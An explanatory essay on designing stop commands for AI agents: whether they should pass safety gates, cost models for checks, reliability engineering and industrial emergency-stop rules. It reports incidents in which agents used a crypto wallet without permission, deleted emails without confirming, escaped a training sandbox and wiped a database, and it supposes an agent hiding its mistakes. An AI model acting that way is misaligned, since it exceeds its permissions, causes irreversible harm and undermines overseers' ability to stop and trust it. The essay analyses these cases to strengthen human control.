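# Should a stop command pass the same safety checks as an AI agent's other actions?

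## What a stop command, a safety gate and an interlock are

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a browser, an email account or a payment service, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Because those steps have real effects, many of the systems that run agents check each one first, for example to see whether a payment is under the limit or whether the agent may write to a folder. People also need a way to stop an agent that is going wrong, and the question is whether the stop command should go through the same checks as everything else.

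Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its shared files and payment account and asks it to clear out old invoices. The agent misreads a folder name, starts deleting records the firm still needs, and pays two suppliers twice. The bookkeeper notices and types "stop". But the software runs the same tests on this message as on any other request to change the agent's work. It checks whether the sender has the right to alter the task and whether the change would leave the accounts inconsistent. A batch of payments is half sent, so the message fails the second test, and the agent keeps deleting records while the software holds the message for a manager's approval.

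That case is made up, but most of its parts have happened in practice. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model used a crypto wallet without permission in June 2026 to pay the fees for testing an app, though the tokens had little real-world value. A better-known case of trouble stopping an agent involved email. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected an agent to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began acting on her emails without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, and she ran to the computer that hosted it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds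 of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt to delete them. According to the database, the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. That explains why the agent didn't ask for approval, but not why her stop messages failed.

Yue's agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Its current documentation describes one way a typed stop can have no immediate effect, though this may not be what happened to Yue. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a message that arrives while the agent is working normally joins the work in progress, but it does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. If the model has asked for several calls in sequence, the software checks for new messages between them and can skip the rest. If it has launched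 the calls in parallel, they all run before the model receives the message and produces a next step. OpenClaw's developers warn that a request to stop in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". Authorised stop commands take a separate cancellation path, which reports what happened.

Whether a message stops an agent depends on what the system counts as a stop command. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists the standalone messages that trigger an abort, including "stop", "halt", "please stop" and "stop doing anything". "Stop deleting the invoices" is not on the list, so it would presumably be treated as ordinary conversation. Other makers avoid the problem of wording by providing a button. Replit's *message queue*, the guide to a coding agent's interface, describes a Stop control that interrupts the current turn without waiting for queued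 messages.

### The terms

A stop command is an instruction from outside a system to stop all or part of its operation. A safety gate is a control that allows an action only if it meets stated conditions. The gate uses an admissibility check to determine whether the action is allowed in the current state.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, writes the gate's check as a function $\mathrm{Adm}(s,a)$, which takes the state of the system $s$ and a proposed action $a$ and returns true or false. Because the result depends on the state, the same transfer of funds can be admissible at noon and inadmissible a second later if another transaction has drained the account. Fernandez's gate can allow an action, refuse it, or escalate it, which means suspending it until a supervisor decides.

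When a safety gate refuses or escalates an action, the system stays as it was. For a payment, this is the cautious result, because the money hasn't moved. But a gate designed to hold back doubtful actions will also hold back a doubtful stop command, and the agent will keep running.

Fernandez's formalism also divides all events into agent actions, which the gate governs, and environment actions, which change the system from outside and cannot be prevented, delayed or reordered by the gate. A designer who uses this scheme has to classify the operator's "stop" as one or the other, and much of the disagreement about stop commands is over that classification.

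An interlock blocks a function until a condition is met. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and many washing machines keep the door locked until the drum is still. An interlock can also block a stop. Software that prevents a process from ending while a database write is unfinished has this kind of interlock. The bookkeeper's firm had one too, in effect, since an unfinished payment batch was enough to hold her stop command. An interlock can be as simple as a bolt or a single line of code, and it need not involve any judgment about a request.

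Gates and interlocks for agents sit mostly in the agent program, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out the actions it requests. Law professor Oren Perez emphasizes this division in *The Law of Stop* (2026), explaining that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which the program that holds the account carries out. An operator can therefore halt the program by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces. Corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating them, is a different property. A program can stop a model that lacks it, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the program.

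### The stop path

The stop path is the series of steps between the first sign of trouble and the system coming to rest. Somebody has to notice the problem and issue a stop command. The system then has to identify the sender, check the command, deliver it to whatever is running and execute it. Finally, the whole system has to settle into a state that does no further harm.

An agent can finish doing damage before anyone notices. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that a coding agent wiped out a developer's work. If those figures are right, the agent deleted about 466 files a second, and a ten-second delay anywhere on the stop path would have let it delete about 4,700 more.

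Very often, nobody issues a stop command. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents the study retained. Those incidents include deepfakes and fraud as well as runaway agents, so the figure doesn't measure how often a check delays a stop. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, Perez's coding suggests that legal authority or technical capacity was missing. For agentic systems, it was mostly technical capacity.

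An agent can also misidentify the sender of a command. Perez recounts a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. The command passed through the rest of the path without trouble, when it should have been stopped.

The bookkeeper's message got stuck at the checking stage. Delivery can add to the delay even after approval, for example when a long tool call has to finish first, and execution may reach only part of the system. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports on an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

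The path ends in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act neither defines the phrase nor sets out how to reach such a state. The safe state isn't obvious in the invoice case either, because halting everything at once ends the deletions but leaves some suppliers paid and others not.

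Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault puts the system into a safe state, usually a halt. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports a fail-safe suggestion from Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI: every data-centre chip would need a keep-alive message each minute and would stop working if none came. A severed cable or a crashed control server would then stop the chips without anyone sending a stop command. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, and is used where a sudden halt would be dangerous, as in an airliner's flight controls.

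A stop path can go wrong in two opposite ways. In a missed stop, something blocks a needed stop, or the stop fails or comes too late. A wrongful stop is one that nobody needed, that nobody with authority ordered, or that did harm. Perez finds both in escalators, whose red button is an emergency stop, a function that a person starts with a single action to avert present or imminent danger. In February 2026 a man lay caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than twenty minutes while riders passed the marked button; he died ten days later. But an abrupt halt can throw riders down the steps. Washington's transit authority at first chose not to publicise its buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. These buttons had no admissibility check, so removing the gate doesn't eliminate missed stops.

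### An agent that stops something else

Agents often switch off servers and scheduled jobs, and perhaps one day they will switch off pumps. An agent's decision to turn off a server is an action like any other. It comes from inside the system, it can be mistaken, and the usual reasons for checking an agent's actions apply in full. It is easy to confuse with stopping the agent itself because the same words are used for both. A crude filter that flagged every request containing "shut down" would catch either one.

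In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent in charge of allocating energy diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Cutting off the plants is an agent's action, which a safety gate should have caught. The operators' command to halt the agent is a stop command. Halting the agent doesn't immediately restore the water, because the plants need days to recover.

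Some stop commands are also an agent's own actions. When one agent directs several others and ends the work of one of them, the command reaches the subordinate agent from outside, but it is also an action that the directing agent chose. OpenClaw users are advised to ask the agent to run a kill command when they want to end a background process it has started. The person's stop command then becomes the agent's tool call, and any checks that apply to tool calls would apply to it.

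### What "stop" can mean

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report from an international meeting of researchers in Singapore, defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. Redirecting an agent is not the same as stopping it, though the definition covers both. OpenClaw's developers make the same distinction: "Stopping already-running work is a different intent from redirecting future work."

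Pausing suspends the work and keeps what is needed to resume it, including the agent's memory of the task and usually its passwords. Ending a task discards the run, but the agent can still take up another task. Neither takes back what the agent has already sent. Perez observes that stopping a model from producing new output may leave earlier instructions waiting to be carried out, and that shutting down the agent program's server doesn't prevent someone from restarting the program elsewhere.

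When an agent's access is revoked, it may keep running, but its credentials no longer open the payment account or the file store. This can be the quickest way to end a particular harm, but it blocks only the access that was revoked. An agent that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or find a different route.

Cutting power can stop an agent locally. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall. But this affects only the machines on that power supply. Perez adds that it may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and that it doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made.

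Retiring a system permanently is mostly an administrative job. Bengio and colleagues, who leave the subject to future research, mention deleting or exporting data, revoking credentials, ending sub-agents and background tasks, releasing cloud resources and preserving evidence for auditors. Hardly any of this is urgent. A check that would be intolerable on an emergency stop may do no harm on a retirement planned for next month, so anyone writing a rule for "stop commands" has to specify whether it covers emergency stops, planned retirements or both. Bengio and colleagues favour a graduated response that starts with slowing an agent down, moves to pausing and isolating it, and ends with terminating it.

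### Three answers

Designers have three broad options. They can send a stop command through the same gates as the agent's other actions, because a stop can do harm and an impostor can forge one. Exempting it would leave open a way to cause the damage the gates are meant to prevent. They can exempt it from all gates, because any gate can fail, possibly just when the system behind it is misbehaving and people most need the stop. Or they can give it separate, lighter checks, because a few conditions, such as confirming who sent the command, may prevent enough wrongful stops to justify the delay they add.

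If a stop command must pass the same gates as the agent's other actions, the bookkeeper's message waits for the manager, and so would a stranger's attempt to halt the firm's payments. If it passes no gates, the deletions end as soon as the command arrives, but the batch is left half paid, and anyone who can reach the control can also stop the agent. Separate checks might confirm that the sender is the bookkeeper, over a channel that bypasses the agent's message queue, and then stop the agent without checking the payments.

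## What a check on the stop command costs and what it saves

A check on a stop command helps when it rejects a wrongful stop and does harm when it blocks or delays a stop that people needed. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on a few quantities that a designer can compare directly.

Let $p$ be the chance that an incoming stop command is warranted. The check blocks a share $a$ of warranted stops and a share $b$ of unwarranted ones. A missed stop causes a loss of $M$ and an unwarranted stop causes a loss of $W$, in the same unit. The system does harm at a rate of $h$ per second while it keeps running, and the check takes $d$ seconds.

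Without the check, every command takes effect at once, and the only expected cost is that of wrongful stops, $(1-p)W$. The check removes a share $b$ of that, so it saves $(1-p)bW$ per command. In return, a share $a$ of the warranted stops never happen, at a cost of $M$ each, and the rest happen $d$ seconds late, at a cost of $hd$ each. The check pays only if

$$(1-p)\,b\,W \;>\; p\,\bigl[a\,M + (1-a)\,h\,d\bigr].$$

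### One check, two answers

In a hypothetical example, the emergency button of an agent with wide access to a firm's systems has a check that works instantly ($d=0$), blocks 1% of warranted stops and catches 90% of unwarranted ones. Nine presses in ten are warranted. A missed stop does 1,000 units of harm, and a wrongful stop does 1, because somebody only has to restart the job. On average, the check prevents 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 units of harm per command and causes 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9, a hundred times as much.

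The same check could also apply to an agent whose work is expensive to interrupt and whose stop control many people can reach. If half the commands are warranted, a missed stop causes a loss of 100, and a wrongful stop causes a loss of 1,000, then the check prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 450 per command and causes an average loss of 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5.

With no delay, the inequality rearranges to

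$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{W}{M} \;>\; \frac{a}{b}.$$

The right-hand side, which describes the check, is 1/90 in both cases, while the left-hand side, which describes the situation, rises from 1/9,000 to 10. Most of that rise comes from the ratio of the two costs, which changes by a factor of 10,000, while the odds change by a factor of 9. In the first case, setting $p$ to 0.5 would not make the check worthwhile (it would save 0.45 and cost 5), and neither would catching every wrongful stop. With $p$ and the catch rate unchanged, the check would have to block fewer than one warranted stop in 10,000 to be worthwhile.

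Solving for $p$ gives the point above which the designer should leave the check out:

$$p^* = \frac{bW}{bW + aM + (1-a)hd}.$$

In the first case $p^*$ is about 8%, and in the second it is 99.9%.

Doctors face a similar choice when they suspect a disease and have only an imperfect test for it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed that doctors should treat without testing when the probability of disease is above a threshold. The version of this rule in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) has the same formula as the one above, except that it has no delay term. Treatment takes the place of the stop, $b$ is the test's specificity, and $a$ is the share of sick patients the test misses.

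The medical figures illustrate how far the threshold can move. For patients in hospital with HIV and possible tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues report that doctors should skip the test above a 97% probability of disease if the patient is stable, but skip the same test above 23% if the patient is unstable. They also report that clinicians asked to set a treatment threshold by intuition mostly chose 20% to 50%, while calculating it from harms and benefits gave 2% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that clinicians consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. An engineer who chooses $W$ and $M$ by intuition might similarly overrate the harm of a wrongful stop.

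### When delay decides

A check can be perfectly accurate about warranted stops and still be a bad bargain. Let $a=0$, $p=0.9$, $b=0.9$ and $W=100$, and let the running system do harm at 10 per second. The check saves 9 per command and costs 9 for every second it takes. At one second it breaks even. At thirty seconds, perhaps because a manager has to click a link, it costs 270. (The formula overstates very long delays, since $hd$ can't sensibly exceed $M$. Once all the damage is done, a late stop is just a missed one.)

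In practice, $h$ can be very large. On 1 August 2012 a faulty order router at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US markets regulator, SEC (2013), put the eventual loss at more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a ten-second check on the command to stop the router would have cost about $1.7 million, although the loss surely didn't build up evenly. Ten seconds is still small next to the time Knight lost before the market opened, when its staff received 97 automated emails that identified an error and the firm did not act on them.

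Stan reported that the OpenAI agent that got online ran for two and a half hours, so a one-minute check would have lengthened its run by less than 1%. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a much faster case. The founder of a software firm said that an agent wiped the firm's production database and backups in a single call, causing a 30-hour outage. No realistic stop command would have arrived in time, with or without a check, so the harm had to be prevented by checking the agent's own action before it ran.

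In process engineering, the process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act. *Functional safety* (2008), the Bureau of Indian Standards' reprint of international guidance from 2003, advises that when a safety system is the only protection on a continuously operating process, the interval between automatic fault tests plus the time to reach a safe state should be shorter than the process safety time. A designer could count the delay from checking a stop command toward the same limit.

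### Adding conditions one at a time

A safety gate usually applies several conditions, and a designer can apply the inequality to each separately. Suppose $p=0.8$, $M=1{,}000$ and $W=200$, with no delay. A check on the sender's identity blocks 0.2% of warranted stops, for example because a login has expired, and catches 70% of unwarranted ones. It prevents an expected loss of 28 and causes one of 1.6. The designer then adds a second condition, that the accounts must be consistent before the agent halts. This blocks another 5% of warranted stops and catches another 10% of unwarranted ones, so it prevents an additional expected loss of 4 and causes an additional one of 40.

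Compared with having no check, the firm loses 9.6 per command with both conditions but gains 26.4 with the identity check alone. These figures are invented, and a firm whose half-finished batches cost more would get a different result. But a designer who tests the two conditions only together would see that they lose money, and might discard the identity check even though it is useful by itself.

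The share $b$ also depends on the kind of wrongful stop. An identity check blocks an impostor but not an authorised person who has misread the screen.

### The check as a part that can fail

So far $a$ has stood for commands that the check wrongly refuses. A check can also block a stop because it is broken, for example when the server that holds the list of authorised people is down or a certificate has expired.

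*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a series structure as one that functions only if every component functions. If the components fail independently, their reliabilities multiply. Five steps that each work 99% of the time give $0.99^5 = 0.951$, so the series fails about one time in twenty. Where an operator has to act, the 2003 guidance counts everything needed for the action as part of the safety function, including the alarm and the shutdown switch. By the same reasoning, a check that the operator's command must pass would also be part of it.

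Safety engineers measure such a path by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when somebody needs it. Suppose a hidden fault appears at a rate $\lambda$ and the owner tests the equipment at intervals of $\tau$. The chance of a hidden fault is zero just after a test and climbs to about $\lambda\tau$ just before the next one, so the usual approximation for the average is $\lambda\tau/2$. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* gives an example of a component with two hidden failures per million hours and a yearly test. The owner can expect about 56 years of clean tests before one finds a fault, yet the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.009.

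Safety integrity levels are bands of this figure. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) puts level 1 from 0.01 up to 0.1 and level 2 from 0.001 up to 0.01. Each higher level's band is ten times lower, so level 4 begins at 0.00001. A level 2 function therefore reduces risk by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

A stop path that has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand of 0.0044, comfortably in level 2. A check that develops a hidden fault about once in 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, and is also tested yearly has a probability of 0.088. Adding this check to the stop path, with the original equipment unchanged, raises the total to about 0.092, which is the bottom of level 1. The stop path then fails one time in eleven instead of one time in 227.

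Even 0.088 may be optimistic for a check that runs in ordinary software. Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* that the process industry's standard lets designers credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, unless they build it to the standard. Under the same limit, the check would count as 0.1, and the whole path would fall outside the bands.

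A well-built check can add very little to the probability that a stop fails. The 61508 Association works through an example of a system that closes two valves when pressure gets too high. The logic that reads the sensors and decides whether to act contributes 0.0000019 to the probability of failure, compared with 0.00105 from the valves. That logic is duplicated, certified hardware that makes a simple comparison. The added risk of failure counts against unreliable checks on a stop path, but it isn't a reason to reject one this reliable.

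These formulas describe random hardware faults, which occur at some rate $\lambda$. A software bug is present from the first day and blocks the same stop every time, so a failure rate means little for it.

### Finding the faults before an emergency does

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden faults. Proof testing the check more often is one way to bring the path in the example above back to level 2. Monthly tests would lower the check's figure to 0.0073 and the whole path's to about 0.012, just short of level 2. Fortnightly tests would lower the path's figure to about 0.008, which meets level 2.

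That assumes each test reveals every fault, which isn't always true. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's probability of failure on demand is 0.032. A partial test every three months, which moves the valve without closing it fully, cuts that to 0.015. Partial tests every hour would only cut it to 0.014, because the remaining probability comes from faults that the partial test can't reveal.

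HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists several reasons for incomplete tests, including parts that nobody can test in the usual way while the process is running. Stop controls for agents have a similar difficulty. If the bookkeeper's firm had tried its stop command on a Sunday with no payments in progress, the command would have gone straight through, and the test would have missed the one condition that later held it up. Everyday stops can also serve as tests, but only if they take the same path as an emergency stop.

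A stop path also needs repair, and the agent may be running during that time. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the risk for a plant that switches off both of its redundant channels for a month-long repair and keeps operating. Hidden faults contribute 0.000026 to the probability of failure, and the repairs contribute 0.00146, more than fifty times as much. If the plant stops during the repair, the repair contributes nothing. Derbyshire notes that the revised standard requires operators to limit how long such bypasses last and to put other protection in place.

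### Voting between channels

A second channel can make a stop path more or less reliable, depending on how the designer combines the two channels. Ye's example is a pipeline with two shut-off valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so a needed stop fails only if both stick open, but the flow is also interrupted if either one closes when it shouldn't. Engineers call this one-out-of-two voting. Two-out-of-two voting requires both channels to signal a stop, and two-out-of-three voting requires any two of three channels to do so.

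The table uses formulas from Lundteigen and Rausand for failure on demand and from Ye for spurious stops, and assumes that channels fail independently. Here $s$ is the rate at which one channel gives false stop signals, and $r$ is the time to repair it. The worked values are based on one hidden failure per million hours, yearly tests, one false signal per channel every ten years, and eight-hour repairs.

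| Voting | Failure on demand | Value | Rate of spurious stops | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | $\lambda\tau/2$ | 0.0044 | $s$ | one in 10 years |
| One out of two | $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ | 0.000026 | $2s$ | one in 5 years |
| Two out of two | $\lambda\tau$ | 0.0088 | $2s^2r$ | one in 55,000 years |
| Two out of three | $(\lambda\tau)^2$ | 0.000077 | $6s^2r$ | one in 18,000 years |

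A stop command that needs a check's approval is a two-out-of-two vote, since both the operator and the check must agree. This nearly eliminates spurious stops but, if the check is as reliable as the rest of the path, doubles the chance of a missed stop. Adding a second stop button that bypasses the check makes the vote one-out-of-two, but anyone who can reach that button can then stop the system wrongfully. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the general rule for one-out-of-$n$ systems as "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations."

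Two-out-of-three voting among two operators and a monitoring program prevents a single absent voter from blocking a stop and a single impostor from causing one. It requires a third channel, and the time it takes to collect a second vote adds to $d$.

The values in the table are too optimistic because channels share causes of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish a shock that disables several channels at once from a shared stress, such as heat or vibration, that wears them out over time. The standard correction assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures affects all channels at once, which adds $\beta\lambda\tau/2$ to the probability of failure on demand. With $\beta$ at 10%, the two-out-of-three probability rises from 0.000077 to about 0.0005, and shared causes account for about 87% of it. If a tenth of false signals are also shared,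 spurious stops occur once a century. Two software checks that consult the same language model, or log in through the same cloud account, could well share more than a tenth of their failures.

The 61508 Association's pressure system illustrates the combined effect of shared failures and imperfect tests. In the first calculation, which already includes some shared failures, the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. Allowing for more shared failures among the three sensors lowers that factor to 717. Also assuming realistic proof tests, which detect 85% of hidden faults in the valves and 90% in the sensors, lowers it to 295.

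Voting doesn't help when a signal is real but misleading. Lundteigen and Rausand mention flames from welding, which a fire detector correctly senses. Three detectors would all sense them. Spurious stops also do harm beyond lost production. Ye warns that frequent spurious stops undermine operators' trust, which may lead operators to bypass the safety function altogether, and that each restart is another opportunity for human error. $W$ therefore includes the added risk of missed stops later, which favours some check. For systems that are dangerous to halt, $W$ can be comparable to $M$.

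### Quantities that nobody knows

For a new kind of agent, $p$ is a guess. The incident records that Perez coded can't be used to estimate it, because they cover cases that did harm and leave out all the stops that ended uneventfully. $M$ is even harder to estimate, because the inequality depends on its average, which rare disasters can dominate. In the second case above, the check does more harm than good once $M$ averages more than 90,000, even though it looked clearly worthwhile. Suppose a missed stop does 100 units of harm in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and 10 million in the hundredth. The average is then about 100,000, which is above that threshold. A designer with a year of experience might have seen only the cases that did 100 units of harm.

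The agent can also change these quantities, intentionally or not. If it hides its mistakes, past stops will look unwarranted, and a designer who estimates $p$ from the records will underestimate it and overvalue the check. If the agent gains new permissions during a task, $M$ grows after the designer has chosen the check.

Its effect on $a$ may matter most. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend using the average probability of failure on demand for safety functions that operate independently of the equipment's control system and are needed less than once a year. A check inside the agent program lacks that independence. The fault that makes a stop necessary can also make the check block it, as with the half-sent batch of payments, and industrial accidents have followed this pattern. The inequality should therefore use the share of stops the check blocks while the agent is malfunctioning as $a$,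 but routine tests don't measure that share. If it were 30% instead of 1%, the check in the second case would still be worthwhile, saving 450 and costing 15, but on the emergency button it would cost 270 to save 0.09.

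## How emergency stops are kept free of other controls in industry

Long before AI agents existed, makers of presses, saws and conveyors had to decide what to allow between a stop command and the machine stopping. The rules they follow allow very little.

Most of those rules come from two texts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), better known as ISO 13850, is the international standard for the emergency stop function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is binding law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The two have nearly the same clauses on stopping, so the European Commission's guide to the directive still explains the reasons for most of them. The regulation defines machinery as having at least one moving part, so it doesn't cover an agent that only pays invoices.

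### What the rules take off the stop path

An emergency stop that also needed a code or a colleague's agreement would not meet ISO's definition, which calls for a single human action. Under another clause, designers must build the function so that the decision to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Neither the bookkeeper nor the software would then have had to consider the half-sent batch of payments at that moment, because the designer would already have made it acceptable to stop mid-batch.

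The standard also leaves little room for checking who presses the button. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch maker's guide that quotes many of the standard's clauses, includes the rule that the operator and "others who could need to actuate them" must be able to reach the device directly. The button is red, the background is yellow where practicable, and neither should carry any text or symbols. IDEC explains that a person who sees a word in an unfamiliar language may hesitate for a moment. By contrast, OpenClaw has a list of accepted stop phrases, so a user in a hurry has to think of the right words.

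According to the European Commission's guide, the emergency stop should preferably be a pedal or a bar that other parts of the body can push if an operator might have both hands caught. Along a conveyor, it can be a rope.

ISO's standard also requires the emergency stop to be available at all times and to override all other functions in every operating mode. Similarly, under the European Union's regulation, the mode an operator selects overrides all other modes except the emergency stop. The European Commission's guide allows manufacturers to restrict entry to maintenance modes, in which a machine may run with its guards open, with an access code. The same control panel can therefore require a code to change the mode but not to stop the machine.

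Regulators take "at all times" literally. Some small drilling machines have a "flap stop", a hinged yellow flap that covers the ordinary start and stop buttons and has a red button on its front. Pressing the red button pushes the flap against the ordinary stop button. In the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2015), the officials and experts who interpret the directive rejected this device as an emergency stop because the red button does nothing if a user leaves the flap open.

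If a machine has several control positions, the European Union's regulation requires the one in use to lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. According to the European Commission's guide, the lockout is meant to prevent confusion and contradictory commands. Two people who both press stop don't contradict each other, so the exception does little to undermine that purpose.

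The regulation also gives stop controls priority over start controls. The guide gives two reasons: one operator's start command should not override another's stop, and people must still be able to stop a machine whose start control has failed and keeps sending its signal. The second reason would apply equally to agent software stuck in a loop, issuing itself new work.

The European Union's regulation also requires that a failure of the power supply or network connection not prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command, and that automatic and manual stopping remain unimpeded. The equivalent clause of the 2006 directive covered only power. For machines that need energy to stop safely, the European Commission's guide suggests stored energy or a reserve supply. A stop control that worked only while a phone had a signal would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for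 unimpeded manual stopping.

A related problem is that a person may hit an emergency button on a portable or wireless control panel that isn't connected to anything. The standard, as quoted by IDEC, says at least one emergency stop must always be available on the machine itself. The manufacturer must also take steps to prevent confusion between live and dead buttons, such as lighting up the live ones, covering the dead ones or providing proper storage for disconnected panels.

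### What the stop must not do

These rules make the button easy to press, but the stop itself must also be safe. ISO requires that hazardous movements end without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention. To achieve this, a designer can choose how fast the machine slows down, whether the power goes off at once or only after a controlled halt, and whether the parts stop in a set order. Some equipment may have to keep running. One of the standard's examples is the magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place and might release it if the power went off. The European Commission's guide adds cooling systems and dust extractors. These choices only affect what happens after the button is pressed, and the machine must still respond to every press.

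The emergency stop takes priority over all other functions, but it must not impair other protective functions. ISO's examples are fire suppression and the release of trapped people. If a machine has closed on someone's arm, stopping it isn't enough, because rescuers also need it to open. The European Union's regulation therefore requires the emergency stop to trigger certain safeguarding movements, or let people trigger them, where necessary.

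The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on hand-held machinery or on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. The European Commission's guide explains that stopping faster could make some machines lose stability or break up. On machines without an emergency stop, the normal stop control has to serve in an emergency, so it must be easy to see and quick to reach, even for people who don't know the machine. A manufacturer who leaves out the emergency stop therefore can't put the normal stop control behind a gate.

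By default, ISO requires an emergency stop button to stop the whole machine, with an exception where halting all the linked machinery could create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. If a designer divides a line into zones, people must be able to tell at each button what it stops, and, in a clause that IDEC quotes, pressing the button in one zone must not prevent anyone from starting an emergency stop in another. Where machines work together, the European Union's regulation requires that the stop controls be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. An AI agent that has started several subordinate agents poses a similar problem, since halting only the first agent may leave the others running.

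One clause does look like a check on whether a stop command is allowed. If parts of a machine must start or stop in a particular order for safety, the regulation requires devices that enforce the order, and the European Commission's guide explains that incorrect start or stop signals must then have no effect. But the guide also describes a normal stop control that halts the parts of a complex machine in sequence, and ISO lists a predetermined shutdown sequence among the appropriate ways to carry out an emergency stop. Read together, these provisions allow a machine to reject a command to stop one part too early but still accept a command to stop everything, which it carries out in the right order without the operator needing to know that order.

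According to both texts, the emergency stop is a backup to guards and other safeguards and can't replace them. It depends on somebody noticing the danger in time.

### Accidental presses and the protective collar

A button that anyone can press with one movement will sometimes get pressed by accident, when a person leans on it or a load swings into it. On construction and mobile machinery, some manufacturers fit a raised collar around the button to prevent this and to keep debris from building up and jamming it. But a collar also makes the button harder to press on purpose, especially with a gloved hand or an elbow.

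The European Commission's 2015 guidance accepts collars around emergency stop buttons only if they don't impair access to the button. It considers a full collar unacceptable in principle, although a manufacturer could show by testing that a particular one is suitable. According to IDEC, the emergency stop standard did not permit switch guards on machinery such as machine tools until its 2015 revision, which allows them as a last resort. Designers should first try to prevent accidental presses by placing the button away from heavy traffic or choosing a different type, size or shape of device. They should use a shroud only if it is necessary and other measures are not practicable. Whatever they choose must not interfere with operating the device.

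A collar is a physical check that only distinguishes a deliberate press from an accidental one. It does not test whether the person is authorised or has judged the situation correctly. The rules put the simplest measures first. Moving the button out of the way of passing trolleys, for example, can prevent accidents without slowing a deliberate press, provided the button stays within reach. For agent software, the nearest equivalent is probably a stop control set well apart from the buttons people click all day. A box that asks "Are you sure?" would catch the same slips, but it would delay every genuine emergency stop.

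### A path around the logic

Chemical plants and refineries go further and let the operator bypass the computer. Their automatic protection usually consists of sensors that measure the process, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and final elements, such as valves, that carry out the action. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, required a manual way to operate the final elements, such as an emergency push button, that is independent of the logic solver, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise (IEC, 2003). The button's signal reaches the valves even if the logic solver has crashed or failed to detect a hazard.

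An independent button does not help when a valve is stuck, because the button works through the same valve. It helps more against programming errors, wrong settings and dangers that no sensor measures, since a person can see smoke that the logic solver has not detected.

A stop path can also be lost unnoticed during maintenance, when technicians sometimes have to bypass part of the protection to test or repair it. The IEC advised installing bypasses so that alarms and manual shutdown keep working, and required key locks or passwords on the bypass switches. The lock or password guards against someone disabling the safety system, which is the action that needs a check.

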